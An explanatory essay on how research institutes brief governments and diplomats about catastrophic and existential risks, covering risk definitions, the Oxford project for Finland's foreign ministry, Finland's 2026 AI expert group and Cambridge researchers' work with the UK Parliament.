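# Advising Governments and Training Diplomats on AI and Other Catastrophic Risks

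## Catastrophic risks and the officials who deal with them

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. The usual examples are nuclear war, a pandemic started by an engineered pathogen, the eruption of a supervolcano and now advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some research institutes explain both kinds of risk to ministries, parliaments and diplomats, most of whom deal mainly with more immediate problems.

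### Definitions and thresholds

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It includes extinction and also any catastrophe whose survivors could never rebuild an advanced society, because humanity would still lose the future it might have had. The U.S. Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. Under U.S. law, a permanent collapse with survivors would therefore be only a global catastrophe.

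There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" but gives no number. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of the subject, cites a proposal by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković for a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets it at a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) sets it at 5 billion deaths. At the low end, *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports a study of 272 AI experts that classed an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused more than 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses.

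The gap between 1 million and 5 billion, a factor of 5,000, can mislead people. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. A diplomat who hears this finding without the threshold for "catastrophic" may well imagine billions of deaths.

Even a carefully chosen threshold of 10 million deaths includes cases that nobody who uses it seems to have in mind. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, notes that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. The definition must tacitly mean something new and sudden, but then it misses slow harms such as the gradual effects of climate change. The study keeps the threshold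 and adds other measures, including the stability of governments and quality of life.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define an existential catastrophe by how history turns out or by how an event affects humanity's prospects when it happens. Officials in the middle of a collapse could use only the second kind of definition, since nobody would yet know whether the survivors would recover.

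### The grid of scope and severity

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), an Oxford report that Finland's foreign ministry paid for, offers a simpler way in. It rates the seriousness of any risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), its severity (how badly) and its probability. The first two make a grid, which the report fills with examples:

| Scope | Damaging | Catastrophic | Fatal |
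|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Ozone layer depletion | Global warming of 6°C | Asteroid causes human extinction |
| Local | Increase in regional air pollution | A severe regional epidemic | Genocide of an entire nation |
| Personal | Broken arm | Paralysis after a car crash | Death |

Existential risks belong in the top right corner. The grid is useful for teaching because anyone can place a familiar injury, such as a broken arm, on it, but it loses some of what Bostrom's categories covered. The word "fatal" suggests that an existential catastrophe kills everyone, while the report's own definition, like Bostrom's, includes catastrophes that leave survivors who cannot rebuild. Bostrom called the corresponding level of severity "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. He also extended the scale of scope beyond "global" to harms that affect many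 generations and harms that affect nearly all future generations.

The grid leaves out probability, on which experts differ most. The Global Priorities Project cited an estimate of around a 10 per cent chance of 6°C of warming if emissions followed a medium-high path. Seven years later, Willis and colleagues put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1 per cent. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the older one concerns eventual warming on one emissions path, but an official who sees both should still be given an explanation of the gap.

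The classic argument for separating the top right corner from its neighbours is Derek Parfit's, which both Bostrom and the Oxford report quote. Parfit, a moral philosopher, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two, because only the last ends human history. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there could be about 10^16 more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

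The argument depends heavily on the assumption that possible future lives count in full. Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject this assumption. They also object that, followed consistently, the argument would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, which no democratic government could do. That seems right, so an argument that persuades philosophers may be a poor one to bring to a finance ministry.

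### Why governments underinvest

Reducing these risks is a global public good. Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude others from it. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) notes that if one country cuts its greenhouse gas emissions, every country gets the milder climate. A national government can tax everybody to provide such goods, but there is no world government to do this for the planet.

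Suppose a measure costs a country 10 units and yields 100 worldwide, including 3 at home. The world would gain 90 on balance, but the country would lose 7, so it would not act alone. If there are 33 such countries, and each gains 3 from every country's measure, then when all of them act, each pays 10, receives 99 and ends 89 ahead. But a country that drops out while the other 32 continue receives 96 and pays nothing. It ends up 7 units better off than if it had taken part, the same 7 it would have lost by acting alone. Economists call this free riding, and it explains why an agreement that benefits every member can still be hard to keep.

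This logic does not always hold. A country that expects to gain more than 10 units at home will act alone, and some work on catastrophic risk fits this pattern. Rhodes and Kemp single out asteroid-tracking projects funded by NASA, the US space agency. States have also cooperated against their short-term incentives. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989, and nearly all states have ratified it, although it has no central enforcement body.

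Many of the people who would benefit are unborn and have no vote, so the present generation can free ride on them as well. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction also weakens the incentive to prevent it. In its economic model, people who expect to die may still invest for their children, but extinction would kill the children too, so a higher risk makes everyone care less about the future. This is a theoretical result, and real cabinets may not reason this way.

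Lack of precedent can also make people underestimate a risk. They judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an instance, and nobody can recall a human extinction. People also respond weakly to large numbers. The Global Priorities Project cites a 1992 experiment in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. For the newest technologies, governments also have few existing treaties or agencies they could use.

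All this excuses governments less than it may seem. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, even if future generations count for nothing. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17 per cent chance of at least one such disaster in the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of some 9 billion people. An average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

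The inputs are one philosopher's judgements, so the result is only as reliable as they are. But an economist reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most versions of his model, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing AI risk, again without valuing future generations. The amount depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

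If this work is even roughly right, the domestic benefit in the example is often larger than governments suppose, at least in big countries whose own measures can shift the global risk. Governments would then be underinvesting partly because they misjudge their national interest. A briefing can correct that mistake, although it cannot change the payoffs of a public good.

### Who deals with these risks inside a government

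Responsibility is split. An engineered pandemic concerns the health ministry because of the hospitals, the science ministry because of the laboratories and the foreign ministry because of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Each has grounds for thinking that another is in charge, and whichever one pays for prevention will see most of the benefit go elsewhere. It is the public-good problem again, inside one government. Arrangements differ from country to country, but most of the following offices exist in some form:

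| Office | Its part in catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Foreign minister's office | Manages the minister's time, speeches and meetings. It can make a subject a priority quickly, and a new minister can drop it as quickly. |
| Policy planning unit | Studies long-range questions outside daily business. It has time to read and to talk to researchers, but usually runs no negotiations. |
| Arms-control department | Prepares the state's position on treaties about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and often on military AI. |
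| Permanent mission | Represents the state at an international organisation, such as the UN in Geneva or New York. It negotiates and votes, normally on instructions from the capital. |
| Interior or civil-protection ministry | Plans for emergencies at home. It often keeps the risk register, the government's list of the emergencies it plans for. |
| Parliament | Passes laws and budgets, questions ministers and, in many countries, approves treaties. |
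| National AI institute | Where one exists, tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and reports to the rest of government. |

U.S. law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate with senior designees from sixteen groups of officials on a single assessment of global catastrophic risk. One group consists of the Secretary of State and the under secretary for arms control, and others come from the Treasury, NASA and the Geological Survey. This breadth is reasonable because asteroids and pathogens require different expertise, but it makes diplomats only one group among many. The law requires a new report only every ten years, an interval better suited to supervolcanoes than to AI. At the international level, Rhodes and Kemp, in a text first published in 2019, found no central body with the power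 to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to them.

AI reached foreign ministries later than nuclear weapons or disease did. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project described it as a technology that beat people in narrow fields such as chess, with greater dangers possible later in the century. By May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' briefing book *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) was warning US policymakers that increasingly capable AI worsens the risk of large-scale cyberattacks and of the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Those are established subjects of diplomacy, with their own departments and treaties. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) lists the military use of AI among the dangers that no one can address alone. A country with no leading AI company of its own has little influence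 over the developers except through other governments, and its missions now need a position for the UN bodies that deal with AI. The AI incidents of 2026 have added to the pressure. The size of the risk remains uncertain, and Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about its likelihood or consequences.

### Briefing, advising, training and lobbying

Outsiders who approach these offices may brief, advise, train or lobby officials. Suppose a foreign ministry must decide whether to support an international exercise to prepare for an engineered pandemic. People who brief the officials explain what such a pathogen could do, what earlier exercises covered and what the options cost. Advisers recommend a decision, for instance that the ministry should support the exercise and offer to host it. Trainers teach the diplomats who take part how to negotiate about quarantine or vaccines under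 pressure. Lobbyists press for an outcome, and if the ministry turns them down, they will go to parliament or the newspapers.

The distinction between briefing, advising and lobbying matters in practice. Many countries require lobbyists to register, charities often face limits on political work, and a civil servant may welcome a briefer but be wary of a lobbyist. Yet the categories overlap. A briefer chooses which facts to present and in what order, and an official who asks "what would you do?" is asking for advice. Offering a course on catastrophic risk also implies that the subject is worth a week of a diplomat's time. One rough test is that a briefer, unlike a lobbyist, should be able to regard either decision as a success, provided the officials understood what they were deciding.

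A single document can serve several of these purposes. The first half of the Global Priorities Project's report is a briefing on risks ranging from nuclear war to gamma-ray bursts. The second half makes three recommendations, and its proposals include training courses. The summary says the authors hope to "inspire action from well-placed individuals and institutions", which comes close to advocacy, although one of those institutions had funded the work.

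## How Oxford researchers advised Finland's foreign ministry, 2016 to 2017

Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs commissioned the Global Priorities Project to develop policy priorities on existential risk for the international community, and the project's report came from that commission. The project was a joint venture of two Oxford organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, was a research group in the university's philosophy faculty. The centre is a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The report does not state how much the ministry paid or which side proposed the work, but an appendix explains how the team narrowed more than a hundred ideas to three recommendations.

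### The workshops and meetings

On 8 and 9 February 2016, twenty academics and policymakers from the UK, the US, Germany, Finland and Sweden met in Oxford for a workshop. The Future of Humanity Institute's notice of the event describes a mix of subject specialists, diplomats, policy experts and researchers on existential risk. They had to propose and rank concrete objectives for the next five to ten years. These objectives were to serve broader "strategic objectives", most of which the Oxford researchers had settled beforehand.

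Working in groups, the participants came up with more than 140 objectives. They then ranked them in two sessions, one on impact (how much an objective would achieve) and one on tractability (how feasible it was). Three came out on top:

- a series of side events on existential risk at major conferences, such as the World Economic Forum in Davos or the Munich Security Conference
- a prize of $1 million for an alternative food supply
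- international scenario planning for engineered pandemics.

The organisers were struck by how easy the first two looked, since a single well-resourced group could decide to do either. But only the pandemic planning became a separate recommendation. The side events fit loosely under the report's later call for international attention, and the food prize is not in the appendix's lists of developed proposals.

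Many of the other high-ranking objectives would build capacity, for example by increasing research or awareness, rather than reduce risk directly. Participants often gave lower ratings to direct measures, such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser. According to the notice, work on existential risk may have been at too early a stage for direct measures, or the ranking may have reflected the participants' expertise. The second explanation deserves some weight, because researchers and diplomats know how to run studies and meetings, and people who manage grain reserves might have produced a different list.

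The researchers also travelled to Helsinki for a full-day workshop with several Finnish government agencies. The Future of Humanity Institute reported in a short post that they then held meetings at the Office of the President and with groups working on policy planning and arms control. This was good access for one trip, especially since Finland's president leads foreign policy together with the government. According to the post, the collaboration aimed to raise existential risk with the international community "through diplomatic networks", which made Finland a channel to other governments as well as a client.

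The ministry paid for the work, hosted some of the discussions and commented on the results. The authors thanked it for support and advice that "improved the outcome immeasurably". Such involvement helps researchers write something a ministry can use, but makes it hard for an outsider to tell which judgements were the researchers' alone.

### From 107 proposals to three

The appendix starts from 107 proposals, which came from the authors' own brainstorming, the February workshop and a joint session in June 2016 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge. The February workshop alone had produced more than 140 objectives, and neither account explains the difference. The removal of duplicates does not seem to explain it, because the appendix places that step after the count of 107.

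The authors classified the ideas in several ways to check that they had not missed whole areas. They asked whether a measure would prevent a catastrophe, help people respond to it, help survivors endure the aftermath or help them rebuild. They also asked whether it addressed one risk or many, and whether it reduced risk directly or built the capacity to do so later.

They then removed every proposal that

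- duplicated or closely resembled another
- was too general to imply a clear course of action
- was so specific that only one particular actor could pursue it
- was not relevant to the international community, for instance because it mattered mainly to one research field.

Each member of the team scored the remaining proposals independently and in a random order. Independent scoring stops a confident colleague from influencing everyone else's scores, and a random order spreads the effects of fatigue across the proposals. The team considered how difficult a proposal would be to implement, how much value it would create if implemented, and how many resources were already going towards it. These criteria resemble tractability, importance and neglectedness, which effective altruists commonly use to compare causes.

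The team kept the fifteen proposals with the highest combined scores. It also added two that had just missed selection, because their categories would otherwise have been empty. The report does not give the scores or the weights, so readers cannot tell by how much the fifteenth proposal beat the sixteenth.

For each of the seventeen, the team looked at how the measure would work, the probable size of its effect, possible variants, the institutions involved, similar projects, the timescale, the path to implementation and the tractability. Most of the proposals fell at this stage. Some of the reasons were as follows:

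| Proposal | Why the team dropped it |
|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance for research that creates dangerous pathogens | Plausible, but a matter for synthetic biologists, and a recent US advisory process on such research had closed |
| International agreements on stockpiles of essentials | Fair distribution in a catastrophe might be difficult, and it was unclear whether large stockpiles were cost-effective |
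| A catalogue of the knowledge needed to rebuild civilisation | Better as a separate project, with some overlap with existing work |
| Institutions to protect responsible whistleblowers | Difficult to do responsibly in a way that builds on the existing system |
| A forecasting body for existential risk | A broader organisation could decide for itself how much to spend on forecasting |
| A prize for cheap technology to detect pandemics | Existing funding was sufficient, so extra money might achieve little |
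| Exercises in which one team looks for weaknesses in institutions and another tries to fix them | Difficult to do responsibly with confidential and classified information |

Several of these reasons have little to do with the merit of the idea. The insurance scheme and the catalogue, for example, were rejected mainly because they suited somebody other than diplomats. The authors say they had not done enough analysis to decide whether the discarded ideas were good or bad. Another government could reasonably reconsider them.

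One of the seventeen was to train diplomats through a short course at a body such as UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research. The team merged this idea into a broader proposal to build international attention to existential risk, along with lobbying the UN, creating a UN centre for existential risk, and giving future generations more weight in government decisions. After that, the team weighed courses only as part of this package, and the final report discusses their likely effect only briefly. The team expected limited changes in behaviour unless a course tied its lessons to people's daily work.

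Six proposals reached the next stage, where the team consulted specialists in each subject. Three of them became the final recommendations. The other three were an agreement among scientific publishers, support for a World Bank pandemic fund and a large increase in research funding.

The proposed publishers' agreement covered research that could be used for harm as well as good. If one journal refused to print such a paper, another might accept it, so publishers would agree to respect one another's refusals. The team dropped the proposal because export controls might make an international agreement unnecessary and better screening of research before funding would reduce the need for one.

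The World Bank had announced its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in May 2016 to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. It would offer $500 million of insurance cover and between $50 million and $100 million in cash. The authors liked the idea but thought the sums small, since responding to and recovering from the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had cost $7 billion. They discussed the facility in a side note in the chapter on pandemics.

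The proposal on research funding got further than either. The team had marked it for full development and dropped it only "after workshop feedback". The appendix does not identify the workshop or the participants' objections. A research institute that advises a government to spend more on research in its own field could have its motives questioned, and dropping the proposal reduced that problem. It did not remove it, because the final report still suggests that governments and others commission further studies of existential risk, and it names the Future of Humanity Institute among the bodies that could write them.

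The method was most rigorous in its middle stage. The initial list depended on who was invited, and the final choices depended on discussion and feedback that outsiders cannot reconstruct. The researchers conceded that another group would very likely have produced different ideas, and that a proper assessment might require a single expert who understood both existential risk and the specific policy. Even so, few advisory reports include so many of the rejected options.

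### The three recommendations

The report's first recommendation was to develop rules for research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. The best-studied method is to spray particles into the stratosphere. The report described this as the only known way to lower global temperatures quickly and cheaply, and so predicted that governments would be strongly tempted by it once climate change became costly. But if a thick layer of particles masked a lot of warming and the spraying stopped for more than a few months, the warming would arrive very fast. A war or a pandemic could cause such an interruption.

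No treaty dealt specifically with geoengineering, and researchers were starting to ask for outdoor tests, some of which could affect neighbouring countries. The report pointed diplomats to two existing texts. The Oxford Principles are five general rules, including public participation and open publication of results. A more detailed draft code of conduct included a scheme to compensate people harmed by geoengineering. Research funding for the whole field was only about $11 million a year in 2013, so the authors thought a modest diplomatic effort could make a difference.

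The report itself raises most of the objections to its proposal. Talk of a technical fix might weaken governments' will to cut emissions. Rules written too early may not suit the eventual technology, and rules written too late may arrive after somebody has begun to use it. The researchers therefore limited their proposal to research and took no position on whether to regulate deployment yet. This was sensible, but it meant the recommendation bore only indirectly on existential risk. They thought outdoor research itself was unlikely to threaten humanity, so the benefit would come later, if research rules led to better knowledge and eventually to good rules on use.

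The second recommendation, on engineered pandemics, was more concrete. International bodies such as the World Health Organization and Interpol already planned for outbreaks, but mostly natural ones. Their plans for deliberate outbreaks tended to involve known diseases such as plague and smallpox, and most planning was national or regional. The researchers wanted international plans for a pathogen modified to be worse than anything in nature, and exercises to test those plans.

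Officials would have to handle such an outbreak differently from a natural one. Health and security agencies would have to work together, and the right response would depend on whether the source was an attack or a laboratory accident. Standard treatments might fail, and an attacker could release the pathogen in several places at once, making it harder to contain within a region.

The natural first step was a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which participants decide, in role, how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. The report gives one example of an exercise that seems to have changed policy. In 2002 the US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, partly because a simulated outbreak had exposed how badly prepared it was, though fear of bioterrorism was also high after the attacks of 2001. The main obstacle was trust, because a country that joins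 a realistic exercise may have to reveal what its defences can and cannot do. The report suggested beginning with the European Union or the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A group of willing states could also work alongside the formal institutions and report back to them, without waiting years for a treaty to change.

The third recommendation was to build international attention to existential risk and support for reducing it. It included declarations, further reports, training courses, political representation for future generations and a possible UN office. It was the broadest of the three recommendations and the hardest to test, and the researchers acknowledged that all of these steps might succeed and still produce no tangible result.

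None of the three recommendations was specific to AI, although the report described superintelligence, a system better than humans at all relevant intellectual tasks, as a possible existential risk. It also cited a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, but warned that the sample was small and such opinions unreliable. The report does not explain why it made no proposal on AI. One possible reason is the rule against ideas that mattered mainly to one research community, because the report presented the control of advanced AI largely as a set of unsolved technical problems. None of the recommendations was specific to nuclear war either, although the report discussed it first among the leading risks. The recommendations were based on what diplomats could usefully do next, but someone who read only the three headings could easily mistake them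 for a ranking of dangers.

### The launch and what followed

The authors launched the report at the Finnish embassy in London in 2017. The University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* presented the findings a little more boldly than the report had, saying that enshrining specific commitments in international law would help. The report said binding commitments would be difficult until more states supported decisive action, and it advised against pursuing one example, a new crime against humanity for recklessly endangering the human species. Press offices often make small changes like this when they summarise long documents, but a foreign ministry that has lent its embassy for the launch may have to answer for them.

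Sebastian Farquhar, the lead author, said the team intended to work further with the Finnish government and others to implement the recommendations, according to *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017), a story in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. The Oxford accounts of the project record workshops, meetings, a report and thanks to the ministry, but no decision that Finland made differently as a result. An official may well have used the material in a speech or an instruction to a delegation without telling Oxford, but the public accounts don't show whether this happened.

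The Future of Humanity Institute, the partner best placed to follow up the work or ask the Finnish participants what they had done with it, closed in April 2024.

Two years later the same ministry took up AI. On 4 September 2026, Helsinki Times' *Finland sets up expert group to assess AI security risks* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen planned to appoint an expert group. According to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*, the group was to examine what AI means for Finland's foreign and security policy and how the country could strengthen its international position, with a focus on strategic competitiveness and the security of Finland and Europe. It had until the end of November to make recommendations, and the ministry gave it a secretariat.

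Patrik Gayer of NestAI, a company that develops AI for defence, chaired the group. The seven other members included Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, the economist Luis Garicano, the China specialist Janka Oertel and several Finnish professors and technology entrepreneurs. They delivered their report on 30 November 2026, according to the foreign ministry, which called the group independent in its release *Asiantuntijaryhmä luovutti ulkoministeri Valtoselle raporttinsa Suomen aseman vahvistamiseksi tekoälyn aikakaudella* (Ulkoministeriö, 2026).

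The title of the report translates as *AI, Geopolitics and Finland*. Much of the press coverage concerned data centres. Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026) reported that the group urged the government to prepare 50 sites that it could lease to developers. The group argued that Finland has the power grid, clean energy, cool climate and land that AI companies need, but that this advantage is temporary because the companies build wherever they can do so fastest. It also warned against offering them cheap electricity.

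The Taiwanese article *芬蘭搶AI籌碼 專家籲用地換研發投資、小國共組安全算力* (聯合新聞網) describes how the group hoped to use these sites as bargaining power. Companies would compete for them by promising research facilities and jobs in Finland, and the other Nordic countries would set the same conditions so that nobody could undercut them. The group also proposed a "virtual embassy", with an ambassador who would deal directly with the leading AI, chip and cloud companies. It advised Finland not to build its own large general-purpose model or adopt national rules stricter than the EU's.

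For the 2017 report, the Oxford researchers spent about a year studying what the international community could do about risks to humanity as a whole, while Valtonen's group had less than three months to consider how one small country could protect its security and gain influence. Neither news account of the group's work mentions a recommendation aimed at preventing a global catastrophe, although Demokraatti quotes Valtonen as saying that AI should remain under human control.

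There is no good evidence that the 2026 group resulted from the Oxford commission, although the same ministry was responsible for both. The ministry's announcement does not mention the earlier project, and none of the group's eight members wrote the 2017 report or appears in its acknowledgements. Valtonen also had her own reasons for interest in the subject. She trained as an engineer in information technology and programmed her first neural network about twenty years ago, according to Verkkouutiset's *Elina Valtonen HS:lle*, a summary of her interview with the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. She told the paper that the chance of humanity one day having to fight AI was "greater than zero". Finnish interest in the distant future need not have come from Oxford either, since the 2017 report cites Finland as a country whose parliament already had a committee for the future.

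## Choosing a route into government

Few institutes get a paid commission like the Finnish one, and those that want one usually have to start smaller, such as by replying to a public consultation. The routes differ in who has to agree before researchers are heard and in how much a government can change at the end. The times below are rough and assume a parliamentary democracy.

| Route | Who opens the door | Time | What it can change | How public | How it fails |
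|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned study | A ministry, or a legislature that orders one | One to two years | The client's priorities | Report usually public, discussions private | The client thanks the researchers and does nothing |
| Evidence to a parliamentary inquiry | A committee, through an open call; oral evidence by invitation | Weeks to write, a year or more until ministers reply | Recommendations that ministers have to answer | Almost entirely | Ministers accept only what they had already planned |
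| Consultation response | Nobody; anyone may reply | Weeks to write, months to see a result | The wording of a draft rule or guideline | Often | It arrives after the main choices |
| Secondment or fellowship | The host office, often with a university or funder | Months to two years | What colleagues know and whom they call | Hardly at all | The person leaves and the knowledge goes too |
| Seat on an advisory group | A minister or agency | Months to several years | The answer to one set question | Members and report usually public | The remit excludes the awkward question |
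| Input to a risk register | The office that keeps the register | One revision, often a year or more | Which emergencies officials plan for | Summary public, full version restricted | The register carries the wrong scenario, or no plan follows |
| Private briefing | An official or politician, often through a mutual contact | An hour, after months or years of contact | One person's view, or one pending decision | Not at all | Nobody follows up, or the official changes jobs |

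### Open calls and invitations

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has tried most of these routes. Consultations are the easiest, because researchers need no invitation. They can also use this route to advise bodies outside their own country. In 2019 CSER told its management board that it had sent advice to a UN panel on digital cooperation, an EU expert group on AI and the US bureau that runs export controls. The UN panel received more than 150 submissions and chose five for an online meeting, including a joint paper by Cambridge and Oxford researchers. That was a good result, but it didn't necessarily mean the paper affected policy. CSER also claimed that its comments had helped to influence the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, but it did not point to a passage that had changed. Researchers can support such a claim by comparing the draft with the final version.

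Parliamentary committees also publish open calls. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSER answered one from the House of Lords on AI. The researchers divided up the drafting in a shared online document and used diagrams to show how the topics connected. The team gave each follow-up question to whoever knew most about it and got the co-authors' agreement before replying. This kind of organisation matters because a committee can want an answer in days, while a group of academics can easily take weeks to agree on one.

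Other routes depend on an invitation. In 2019 the Chancellor of the Exchequer announced that Partha Dasgupta, the economist who chaired CSER's management board, would lead a government review of the economics of biodiversity. Such an appointment gives a researcher far more influence than responding to a consultation does. But the government chose both him and the question, and a scientist cannot use such a review to discuss a different risk, such as engineered pathogens.

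People can also move between research and government temporarily. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy runs a fellowship scheme for civil servants, through which CSER researchers met senior officials. CSER also hosted a foreign policy adviser from the Australian prime minister's office for four months, as well as a former adviser to the president of Finland. Fewer researchers moved the other way. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, mention one secondment with a clear result, but it was to the University of Cambridge's chief financial officer rather than to a government. The researcher, Ellen Quigley, helped develop the university's policy of selling its fossil-fuel investments.

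To advise the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, CSER relied on its contacts and on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that links researchers with officials. The think tank made introductions and taught the researchers how the process worked. They settled the agenda and expectations beforehand and followed scripts to avoid omitting key points. Rios Rojas and colleagues do not say what the Cabinet Office did with the advice. This is a common problem with private briefings, which let officials admit ignorance but keep outsiders from learning what came of the meeting.

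The chapter also covers two international cases: a system for spotting future health risks, which CSER designed with the World Health Organization (WHO), and workshops around the Biological Weapons Convention. In the first case, the researchers co-authored two publications with the WHO, which gave its staff a reason to want the system to work.

All six of the chapter's cases come from interviews and a workshop with CSER's own staff, so they record what insiders thought had worked and say little about approaches that failed. The chapter acknowledges that policy work takes time from the publications on which academic careers depend, and that success is uncertain and hard to credit to anyone. It also quotes the centre's entry for a national assessment of university research, which says the centre's "research and lobbying activity" led governments and AI companies to pay more attention to existential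 risk. A centre that calls some of its own work lobbying should expect officials to treat it as a lobby group, at least on subjects where it campaigns.

### From a student paper to a Lords inquiry

Several of these routes came together in the UK. Cambridge students, with advice from CSER, compared how different countries represent future generations in politics. Three of them, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, wrote a journal article recommending an all-party parliamentary group on the subject. Members of both Houses form these informal groups around a shared interest. The groups have no power over ministers or legislation, which makes them much easier to create than a committee. The students pursued the idea without waiting for publication. According to Beard and Hobson, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations began in 2017, a year before the article came out.

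They set it up by consulting people who had started such groups, finding a broad range of supporters in Parliament and filling in the standard form. By 2019 the group had two coordinators, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon. Before Covid it held a meeting in Parliament on whether the UK was ready for a global pandemic. The speakers were Catherine Rhodes of CSER, Piers Millett of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and David Heymann of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

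The group also wrote a briefing paper to win support for a bill on the welfare of future generations. CSER researchers joined the drafting sessions and worked on strategy with a campaign run by The Big Issue, a magazine that homeless people sell. Its founder, Lord Bird, introduced the bill, which passed the House of Lords but ran out of time in the Commons. Rios Rojas and colleagues still count the bill among the centre's impacts because it got Parliament talking about the long term. That is fair, though prompting discussion is a much smaller impact than changing the law.

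In October 2020, during the pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment and risk planning. Three of its twelve members had declared links with CSER, which put the centre in a better position than any written submission could have. The astronomer Lord Rees, one of the centre's founders, took part in its research, while Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers. A minister later credited Rees with having fathered, or perhaps grandfathered, the committee's report, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

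The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) lists 99 pieces of written evidence and 85 witnesses heard in 29 sessions. Rhodes and Millett, who had spoken at the parliamentary group's meeting on pandemics, appeared as witnesses, as did Simon Beard of CSER and Cassidy Nelson of the Future of Humanity Institute. CSER, Toby Ord and Sam Hilton sent written evidence. Researchers on existential risk made up a small share of the total, as the peers also heard from insurers, generals, flood engineers, a mountain rescuer and three novelists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is not named in the list of witnesses, but such a list can understate the role of organisations that work mainly through private contacts, because they leave few public records.

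The committee also had access to the restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment, on which the UK's public risk register is based. Its members privately discussed possible changes to the assessment with two successive ministers. Evidence given to an inquiry can therefore inform the assessment, even though most witnesses cannot read it.

The peers concluded that the assessment was biased against risks of low likelihood and high impact, which include many global catastrophic risks. They wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting separate emergencies and more into general resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from whatever happens. They had taken evidence on AI, but none of their thirty recommendations dealt with it specifically. Researchers who gave evidence on AI could hope at most for better general risk management, which might later help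 work on AI.

### What became of the recommendations

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), ministers accepted nine of the thirty recommendations, agreed with eighteen in principle, refused two and postponed one. Several of the nine required very little new action. The peers asked for a ministerial subcommittee on risk, which the government had already set up. They also asked it to consider a residential course for rising leaders, and it agreed to consider one. Ministers wrote that their own reviews had separately identified many of the proposed improvements.

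Agreement in principle could commit ministers to very little. The committee's most ambitious proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body outside the ministries under a Government Chief Risk Officer, which would set standards and audit departments. Ministers agreed that accountability should be stronger, but said work within existing structures was already addressing this and promised to consider the office after two other reviews.

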